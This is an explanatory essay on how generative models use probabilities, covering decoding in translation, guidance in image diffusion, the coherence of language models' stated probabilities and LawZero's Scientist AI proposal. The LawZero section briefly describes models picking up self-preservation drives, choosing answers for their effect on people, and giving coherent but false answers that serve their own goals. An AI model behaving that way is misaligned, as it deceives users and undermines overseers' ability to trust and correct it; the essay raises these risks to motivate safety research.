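If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly 60 heads. But so many sequences have exactly 60 heads that one of them comes up about 8% of the time, while all heads practically never does. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to text. It adds that a text made of the most predictable word at every step would carry almost no information, which fits the flat and repetitive output of methods that seek the most probable text.

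Eikema and Aziz trained translation models without label smoothing and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. For 47% of English news sentences translated into German, all 1,000 samples were different. The beam search result was among the samples for fewer than half of the sentences. Across the language pairs they tested, at most a third of the test sentences produced any empty samples, and those produced about one in 1,000. On held-out training data, the samples matched the lengths and word frequencies of human translations better than beam search did.

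Huang and Yuan replied that a sentence has essentially one correct meaning. If the true distribution contains only acceptable translations, then its likeliest translation is acceptable, so a model whose likeliest translation is bad must have inaccurate probabilities. The argument is valid, but real data sets also contain bad examples. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, with one training example in a trillion replaced by one of ten bad outputs. Each bad output then has a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A perfect model of this data would give bad outputs the highest probability, although sampling would almost never produce one.

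Other kinds of noise hurt sampling instead. Suppose each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model's samples will then contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 will have none. But the most likely story has no misspellings, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling.

The empty translations were still an error in Shi and colleagues' models, whose training data contained none. So Huang and Yuan are right that some of the probabilities were wrong. But Eikema and Aziz correctly point out that a bad sentence, even if it is the most likely one, is little evidence about the rest of the distribution.

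### Choosing by expected quality

Eikema and Aziz proposed choosing the translation with the highest expected quality, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Let u(y, h) measure how good translation h is if y is the correct translation. The chosen translation is the h that maximizes the average of u(y, h) over all y, weighted by the model's probabilities.

Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.28, and gives 0.24 each to "the cat sleeps", "the cat is asleep" and "the cat is sleeping". Let the quality score u be 1 for identical sentences, 0.6 for two different cat sentences, and 0 for a cat sentence and the empty one. The empty translation is the most likely, but its expected quality is only 0.28, while that of each cat sentence is 0.24 + 0.48 × 0.6 ≈ 0.53. Picking the most likely sentence is the special case of maximizing expected quality in which u is 0 unless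 the sentences match exactly, and few people would judge a translation that way.

Nobody can average over every possible sentence, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples and chose the one with the highest average similarity to the others. The table gives test-set scores on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Method | English and German | English with Nepali or Sinhala |
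|---|---|---|
| One sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| Highest expected quality among 30 samples | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| Best of 30, chosen by comparing with the reference | 38.3 | 28.9 |

The rule did much better than taking one sample, and it beat beam search where training data was scarce. Part of its advantage may come from using METEOR both to choose and to grade the translations. Even so, it succeeded by using the model's probabilities more fully, since a sentence scores higher when it resembles many others that are likely under the model.

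### Temperature, truncation and current models

The usual way to improve sampling is to reshape the probabilities at each word. Dividing every logit by a temperature T below 1 makes the most likely words more likely. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step and can miss the most likely sentence, as the example with A and B shows. Truncation removes unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.73, 0.27 and 0 after rescaling. Yoshida and colleagues point out that these methods counter the kind of noise that hurts sampling, such as scattered spelling mistakes.

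The gap between sampling and greedy decoding is much smaller in current models. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, by only 1.3 to 1.6 points. Adding top-p sampling changed the score by at most 0.2. *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 with greedy decoding in 22 systems. Most systems preserved the meaning nearly as well when sampling, and the best of the ten samples was better than the greedy translation. At higher temperatures, the samples preserved the meaning less well.

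Post-training contributes to this change. Reinforcement learning can concentrate the distribution much as a lower temperature does, because the usual reward for correct answers is highest at full certainty. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, on translation from English at temperatures from 0 to 1. For German and Chinese, quality was worst near 0.6 and recovered at higher temperatures, while for Romanian it fell steadily as the temperature rose. No experiment here separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of a larger model and more data.

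A model's most likely output can still be bad. Yoshida and colleagues found that it was empty for 70.7% of prompts in the base version of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and for 16% and 7.7% in two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The problem was mostly absent for prompts with a single factual answer. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) notes that researchers still translate with narrow beams because quality falls beyond a certain beam width.

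Wider search also fails when language models reason. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search over whole reasoning steps on 5,975 questions. They scored each step either by the model's own perplexity or with a separate model trained to judge whether a step is correct. The table shows how accuracy changed when the beam width rose from 1 to 4.

| Model | Scored by its own perplexity | Scored by a trained judge |
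|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | About 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral (7B) | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Their explanation is that the highest of many noisy scores probably belongs to a candidate that the scorer overrates. If a correct step is better than a wrong one by Δ, and the scorer's errors have standard deviation σ, their formula predicts that search helps up to about

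1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates. That is between two and three when Δ equals σ, and 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ. The same reasoning suggests why a beam of 1,024 did so much worse than a beam of 16 in Huang and Yuan's experiment.

Many translation researchers therefore keep the model's samples and choose among them by other means. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) sampled at a temperature of 1, with no sharpening, and used a separate quality metric to pick the best translation. Choosing between two samples clearly beat taking one, and the gains began to level off at around 30. Because this method can favor translations that the metric overrates, they evaluated the results with different metrics and human annotators.

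### Guidance in image generators

Image diffusion models have a similar problem. A model that samples from its learned distribution of pictures for a caption often produces incoherent pictures that don't match the caption. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed a remedy in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train one network both with captions and with the caption left blank, so it can estimate two scores at every noise level. The sampler then follows

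γ × (score with the caption) + (1 − γ) × (score without it).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary sampling. A larger γ moves the picture further toward what the caption describes. Nearly all modern text-to-image diffusion models use this method.

People often justify guidance by observing that the combined score is the gradient of the log of

p(x given c)^γ × p(x)^(1 − γ),

where x is the picture and c the caption. This is proportional to p(x) × p(c given x)^γ, so guidance seems to sample pictures as usual but count the caption γ times. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that it generally doesn't sample this distribution. The formula is correct at each noise level separately, but a diffusion sampler needs the distributions at different noise levels to come from adding noise to a single starting distribution. Sharpening a noisy distribution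 is not the same as adding noise to a sharpened one.

Their counterexample has a single pixel whose value follows a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 2 without a caption and variance 1 with one. The distribution that guidance supposedly samples has variance 2/(γ + 1). With γ = 3 and added noise of variance 1, the guided score is −x(3/2 − 2/3), or −0.83x, but the correct score for the sharpened distribution is −x/(0.5 + 1), or −0.67x. The guided sampler therefore pulls too strongly towards zero.

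Bradley and Nakkiran solved the equations exactly for two standard samplers. DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, gives a variance of (2 − 2^(2 − 2γ))/(2γ − 1), and DDIM, which doesn't, gives 2^(1 − γ).

| γ | Variance usually assumed | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

These results assume perfect scores, so neither bad training nor large steps can explain the mismatch. In another example, with two separate clusters of values, guidance also moved the samples away from the centre of the requested cluster. Bradley and Nakkiran showed that, in the limit of small steps, DDPM with guidance instead alternates ordinary denoising with a noisy step towards a sharpened distribution whose exponent is 2γ − 1.

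Guidance may improve pictures for two reasons. First, training images from the web are often cluttered, so people may prefer a distorted distribution to the true one, even if the network's probabilities are accurate. Second, guidance may correct for bad probabilities by keeping the sampler near typical pictures, where the network's estimates are more accurate.

### How accurate the probabilities need to be

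How accurate a generator's probabilities need to be depends on how it chooses its output. Greedy decoding only needs to rank a suitable word first at each step, which supports LeCun's claim that decisions don't require normalized probabilities. Choosing by expected quality needs most of the probability to fall on good answers, so an error of one in 20,000 does no harm, though the same error can make a search for the most likely sentence fail. If altering the probabilities improves a generator's decisions, that is therefore weak evidence that the original probabilities were wrong, especially when users want cleaner text or pictures than the training data contains.

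The translation results show that a network can rank words well enough to translate even when its softmax outputs are far from the true probabilities. They don't show that a network could learn equally well without probabilities, because Huang and Yuan's alternative objective still compares the correct word with an average over the softmax distribution and pushes wrong words down in much the same way as cross-entropy.

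## Do language models' stated probabilities obey probability theory, and does it matter?

A text generator can do its job with inaccurate probabilities, because its users see only the words it outputs. Other programs use the probabilities themselves, and might flag a claim or pass a case to a human whenever a language model's stated probability crosses a threshold. Such a program can act inconsistently if the model's answers contradict each other.

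### Bets that lose whatever happens

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Suppose the system treats each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader can sell it both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one will pay, so the system gets $1 back and loses 30 cents whether or not the claim is true. If the two probabilities summed to 0.7 instead, the trader would buy both tickets for 70 cents, and the system would again lose 30 cents.

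A contradiction spread over several questions takes more bets to exploit. The earlier model of rain and late trains gave a 0.3 chance of rain, a 0.6 chance of a late train if it rains, a 0.2 chance if it stays dry, and a 0.5 chance of a late train overall. The trader sells the model a $1 ticket on a late train for 50 cents, then buys three bets from it:

- $1 if the train is late in rain, for 60 cents, with a refund if it stays dry
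- $1 if the train is late in dry weather, for 20 cents, with a refund if it rains
- 40 cents if it rains, for 12 cents

The table gives the model's gains and losses in cents.

| | Late train | Late in rain | Late in dry weather | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late | +50 | −40 | 0 | −28 | −18 |
| Rain, on time | −50 | +60 | 0 | −28 | −18 |
| Dry, late | +50 | 0 | −80 | +12 | −18 |
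| Dry, on time | −50 | 0 | +20 | +12 | −18 |

The guaranteed loss of 18 cents is the difference between the model's 0.5 and the coherent answer, 0.32.

Hardly anyone lets a language model bet against a trader who can choose either side of every bet, so the Dutch book argument doesn't show that anyone will lose money. But contradictory probabilities can cause other problems. If a model assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a program that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would accept both, so what it does depends on whether someone asked about the claim or its negation.

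Incoherence also reduces accuracy. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The squared errors add up to 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Lowering both probabilities by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, reduces those totals to 0.405 and 0.605. The system could therefore improve its score by making its probabilities coherent, without learning anything about the claim.

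Small contradictions matter very little by this measure. Making the two probabilities sum to one improves the result by half the square of the difference between their original sum and one, so correcting a difference of 0.06 improves it by only 0.0018.

### Questions that differ by the word "not"

Li and colleagues tested negation on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For 100 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other 60 each paired a medical research question with passages from the study, and the task was to decide whether the answer was yes, no or inconclusive. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied, which produced 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

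The researchers compared Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. They obtained Qwen's probabilities either by reading off how likely it was to produce "yes" rather than "no" as its next token, or by asking it to write down a probability.

| System | Average miss from a sum of 1 | Average sum minus 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
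|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |

The two methods gave errors in opposite directions for the same network. With the next-token method, the label "this sentence follows from the other" got an average probability of 0.11 and its negation got 0.42, for a total of 0.53 when it should be one. The probabilities the network wrote out summed to slightly more than one on average. A measure of a model's coherence therefore means little without the method used to extract the probabilities.

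Jev's average miss is about five times what repeating identical questions would produce, so it isn't just noise. Most of it comes from cases where Jev is unsure. The average miss was 0.142 when Jev gave the label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it gave less than 0.1 or more than 0.9. But greater confidence doesn't fully explain Jev's advantage over the next-token method. On pairs where both gave the statement a similar probability, Jev's miss was 0.028 and the next-token method's was 0.257.

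Jev does worse when a question has more than two possible answers. When it was asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three labels, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities always sum to one if a single question asks it to choose among the labels, but they then differ from its yes-or-no probabilities by 0.09 on average.

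Sensitivity to wording may explain part of these results. "Not the first label" and "either the second or the third label" describe the same event, yet Jev's answers to the two phrasings differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation error. Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases that keep the same logic, so they can't say how much of the error comes from the word "not". They also ran Qwen without step-by-step reasoning. Other models do much better on this test, and Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

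### Questions that depend on a hidden fact

A model can pass the negation test by answering one question and subtracting from one. The law of total probability is harder to satisfy by a shortcut. One of Potash's items asks whether a textile plant will close. The Vigoum Gazette reports that it won't, and the model must judge from track records and other reports whether the Gazette is a careful source. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is

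0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't look back and make its answers agree. The test compares the model's direct answer with the answer its other probabilities imply.

Potash measures the gap between the two in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, doubling a chance from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising a 50% chance to 67%. When both answers are close to 50%, a gap of 0.1 is roughly 2.5 percentage points. In the rain-and-train example, the gap between the contradictory values, 0.5 and 0.32, is 0.75 in log-odds.

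| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation between gap and error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
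| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap estimates what remains after removing the noise from rewording, using the subset of questions that Potash asked in three wordings. It gives extra weight to large contradictions, so it can exceed the average gap. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and badly off on a few. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's contradictions changed with the wording about as much, but many didn't average out to zero, so asking again wouldn't remove them.

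The models did best when they could calculate coherent probabilities. On the simpler items that stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest for claims made of several linked parts, with sources described only in phrases such as "almost always correct". On these items, the gaps ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning didn't reliably produce a smaller gap.

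Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 log-odds had two to five times the average error of those with a gap of at most 0.1. Arithmetic guarantees part of this correlation, because if two answers to the same question differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The correlation is still useful, because a user can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer.

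One contradiction pointed to a specific mistake. DeepSeek saw a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and was asked for the chance that a battery would keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. It answered 0.6735, the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from the line whose batteries did better with slow charging, so the figure is too high for batteries in general. DeepSeek's answers about each line separately implied the correct figure, 0.605. GLM made the same kind of mistake on another question about the same table.

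The average gaps come from only 90 items per model and the persistent gaps from only 57, so the uncertainty ranges are wide and Potash can't separate most of the middle-ranked models. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. The difference between the top two models and the weakest three is statistically significant, but the exact ranking is much less certain.

### Checking forecasts before anyone knows the answer

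Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts because the outcomes aren't known yet. Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed such checks in *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (2025). According to Potash, they measure inconsistency by arbitrage, or risk-free profit.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a treaty will come into force by 2030, and a 30% chance that it will do so by 2035. The second chance can't be smaller, because anything that happens by 2030 also happens by 2035. If the forecaster will bet at these odds, a trader can sell them a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the treaty comes into force by 2030, and buy the same kind of ticket for 2035 from them for 30 cents. The trader keeps the 10-cent difference whatever happens, because the payouts cancel out if the treaty comes into force by 2030, and neither ticket pays if it hasn't done so by 2035.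 If it comes into force between the two dates, the trader also gains a dollar.

An arbitrage measure puts violations of different rules on one scale. The sure profit is 30 cents for the claim and its negation, 18 for the trains, and 10 for the treaty. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' forecasts failed checks of this kind. They also describe Jevify, a public audit of Jev that used a similar measure. It found a sure loss of 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for open language models without special tuning.

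Some of the inconsistency may arise when a network turns its internal state into an answer, as the two results for Qwen suggest. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 12 models with probes, small classifiers that read the values of hidden units. The probes estimated how strongly each model treated plain statements and conditional ones ("Given x, P") as true, false or neither. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median change needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. The researchers trained and calibrated the probes themselves, which may account for some of that coherence.

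They also found that how well a belief fits with a model's other beliefs helps to predict the model's behaviour. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, so its belief that Oslo is in Norway fits less well with its other beliefs. In 83% of model and subject combinations, beliefs that fit less well shifted more when a user challenged them, even after the researchers matched beliefs on probability.

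### Do models learn from a prompt as a Bayesian would?

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Many researchers have suggested that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this using a property that Bayesian predictions have whenever the order of the examples doesn't matter. If new examples are sampled from the model's own predictions and added to the prompt, its predictions must stay the same on average.

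Take a Bayesian who considers every bias of a coin equally likely and then sees seven heads in ten flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3. If the Bayesian imagines that flip landing heads, the probability for the following one rises to 9/13. If the imagined flip lands tails, the probability falls to 8/13. The average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

the same as before. A learner that moved to 0.75 after imagined heads and 0.6 after imagined tails would average 0.70, and so would have become more confident in heads without seeing anything. Mathematicians call a sequence of predictions that passes this test a martingale.

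Falck and colleagues illustrate why the property matters with a drug company that has results for half of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a language model to predict the results for the other 50, then uses the completed data to decide whether to continue. If the model lacks this property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it predicts that patient's result first or last, even though the order is arbitrary.

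The researchers gave several models 50 flips of a coin with a known bias, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from Bayesian predictions on a medical example written in words. These models are several generations old.

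Even a model that rarely departs from the Bayesian rule is likely to do so at least once in a long continuation. If it has a 1% chance of departing at each flip, 63% of 100-flip continuations will contain at least one departure. Falck and colleagues therefore used short continuations in most of their tests.

A failed martingale test differs somewhat from the contradictions in the other experiments. A left-to-right model's next-token probabilities always define one joint distribution over texts, so a trader who bets only on how a single text continues can't make a certain profit. If the model fails the test, the order of the flips matters in that distribution. The contradiction appears when someone lists the same patients in two different orders and gets different probabilities for the same patient.

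In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that these failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction but argue that the harm to predictions can be small. They measure it as extra log loss, the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds that of a Bayesian. Suppose the Bayesian probability of an outcome is 0.7, and the model gives 0.75 with the examples in one order and 0.65 with them in the other. The extra loss averages about 0.009 bits per prediction, compared with a total loss of one bit for predicting a fair coin flip. Averaging the model's two answers gives exactly 0.7 and removes the extra loss. Chlon and colleagues proved that the extra loss always equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus the loss added by relying on a single order.

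In the experiments, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 predicted the next example after 256 examples with an extra loss of 0.020 bits when there were two possible outcomes and 0.039 bits when there were four. The 14-billion-parameter version had extra losses of 0.011 and 0.022 bits. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a simpler method that uses the observed frequencies.

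Both results can be right, because a strict test can detect differences that hardly affect any single prediction. If a model lost 0.02 bits on each of 1,000 independent predictions, the data would typically favour the Bayesian model by 20 bits, or a factor of about a million. But models are closer to Bayesian on some tasks than on others. When Qwen2.5 had to predict a number from two other numbers, its extra loss was still 0.318 bits after 100 examples. The figures also cover only the next outcome, so they don't test whether a drug company could rely on a model to generate 50 patients in a row.

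Training directly on Bayesian predictions doesn't ensure exact coherence either. TabPFN, a transformer for predicting from tables of data, trains on artificial data sets drawn from a known prior. In the ideal limit, minimizing its loss would make it exactly Bayesian. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the trained network violates the martingale property. The paper nevertheless estimates the network's uncertainty about the underlying pattern by measuring how much its predictions still move as examples arrive. The proof requires only a weaker condition that lets errors in opposite directions cancel. As the number of examples grew, the resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true value nearly as often as intended.

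### LawZero's case for training coherence in

LawZero, a Montreal research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to use Bayesian training to make AI safer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a design called Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that today's training can give models goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and training on human approval rewards answers for their effect on people.

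In a non-technical overview for LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as depending on the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. The plan is to limit the first two while increasing the third. The system would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, rather than choose answers for their effects.

The design begins with a program that would rewrite each source in the training data as statements that are either true or false, most of them recording what someone said. For example, the data would include the statement that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", but not the claim itself. The program would record only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

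A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior under a prior that favours shorter explanations. Another network, the Explainer, proposes unstated facts that would help explain a statement. If the statement is that someone made a claim, the proposed facts must include whether that claim is true. The Predictor estimates the probability of each proposed fact and of the statement given those facts. The system can then average the results, which is the calculation behind Potash's test.

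The training loss must be one that is zero only when every answer equals the posterior. The posterior obeys the law of total probability, so if the direct and averaged answers disagree, at least one is wrong and the loss is above zero. The approach builds on Richardson's account of training as removing inconsistency. Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

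Before releasing an answer, the system would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase was too large, the system would withhold the answer. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would therefore have to underestimate the danger repeatedly while its other answers remained accurate and consistent. Coherence matters to the safety argument because it makes a false estimate harder to sustain. The Predictor would also have to distort every related estimate, and each distortion that conflicts with the data or another answer increases the loss.

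Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group all possible Predictors by loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. The probability is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and the paper offers informal arguments for it.

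One of those arguments uses the example of a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that can cause widespread harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% probability and the mistakes were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

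But the number is so small because it assumes that the mistakes are independent. If a single blind spot caused all the mistakes, and 1% of Predictors had it, the chance would be 1%. Real errors can share a direction, as Jev's did when it gave the three labels too much probability on 159 of 160 items. The persistent contradictions that Potash measured mostly varied from item to item, which is more encouraging for LawZero. Neither experiment tested estimates of harm or a network trained as LawZero proposes.

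### What LawZero has shown so far

The paper offers theoretical evidence. It proves the safety limit under stated assumptions, and that an exact Bayesian posterior would favour no outcome over another that the prior treats as equivalent. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation, and Bengio and colleagues expect that a real Predictor will never be perfectly consistent. They give requirements for the data-labelling program, but no finished version. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

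The paper answers several objections and partly concedes some. The Predictor can be faithful to the evidence and still be wrong. If the data contain too little information about a danger, even the exact posterior may underestimate it, and the safety argument doesn't cover harm from mistakes of this kind. Another objection is that most of the training data would record what people said, so the Predictor might not learn to answer questions about what is true in fields with few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one underlying fact can explain many people's statements, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments need to test.

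A harder objection is that the network may contain knowledge it never expresses. Requiring it to reason through explicit statements helps with anything language can describe, but not with information that stays in the hidden units. The paper describes this problem as only partly solved. Coherent answers wouldn't rule it out, since a network could be consistently wrong about one topic.

Forecasts that influence events create another difficulty. Suppose depositors withdraw their money when they hear that a bank is likely to fail. Forecasts of 5% and 95% might each prove accurate if published, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. LawZero's design leaves this choice to separate code that follows explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This keeps the choice visible, but someone still has to choose the rules. The paper also doesn't claim that an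 agent built around the Predictor would be safe.

### Do stronger models become coherent anyway?

Potash's results suggest that today's best models are already fairly coherent without LawZero's training. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its combined ones by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Opus was also much more coherent than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

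*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested how well a single number, inferred in each case to represent a model's belief, predicted the model's actions in three domains. For highly capable models, the number explained between 60% and 90% of the variation in their actions. Weaker models' actions followed it only loosely. The study measures how steadily actions follow a belief, so it is indirect evidence about whether stated probabilities obey the rules of probability.

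Coherence doesn't always improve with size or capability. Larger masked language models were no more coherent than smaller ones, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin-flip test. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain GPT-4's result. In Potash's study, DeepSeek had the third-smallest average gap but a persistent gap similar to Gemini's. The seven models differ in developer, training and reasoning settings, so the study can't show that greater capability caused the greater coherence.

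A model can also have a low average gap overall but contradict itself in difficult cases. On claims with several linked parts, described only in words, the average gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were 0.16 and 0.23, or about 4 and 6 percentage points near 50%. Gaps of this size may not matter to someone asking a single question, but they matter more for a system that combines many such judgments, as Scientist AI would, because taking more samples doesn't remove persistent errors.

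If models keep becoming more coherent without special training, there is less reason to use LawZero's method to get consistent probabilities. LawZero's safety concern would mostly remain, because a model with its own goals could have perfectly coherent beliefs and still give false answers when they served those goals. Partly for this reason, LawZero doesn't plan to start the Predictor from an existing language model, so the Predictor would have to learn from relabelled data the coherence that such models already have.

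Someone who only wants better probabilities could add a penalty for inconsistency to an ordinary model's training. This is attractive because the penalty can be computed without correct answers, but it also doesn't identify which of two conflicting answers is wrong. The model that gave 0.5 for a late train could avoid the penalty by lowering that answer to 0.32, or by keeping it and raising the other probabilities.

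Among contradictions larger than 0.5 log-odds in Potash's data, Gemini's combined answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, but Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time. Using the combined answer on every question would have made all seven models more coherent by this test but raised the average error of four of them.
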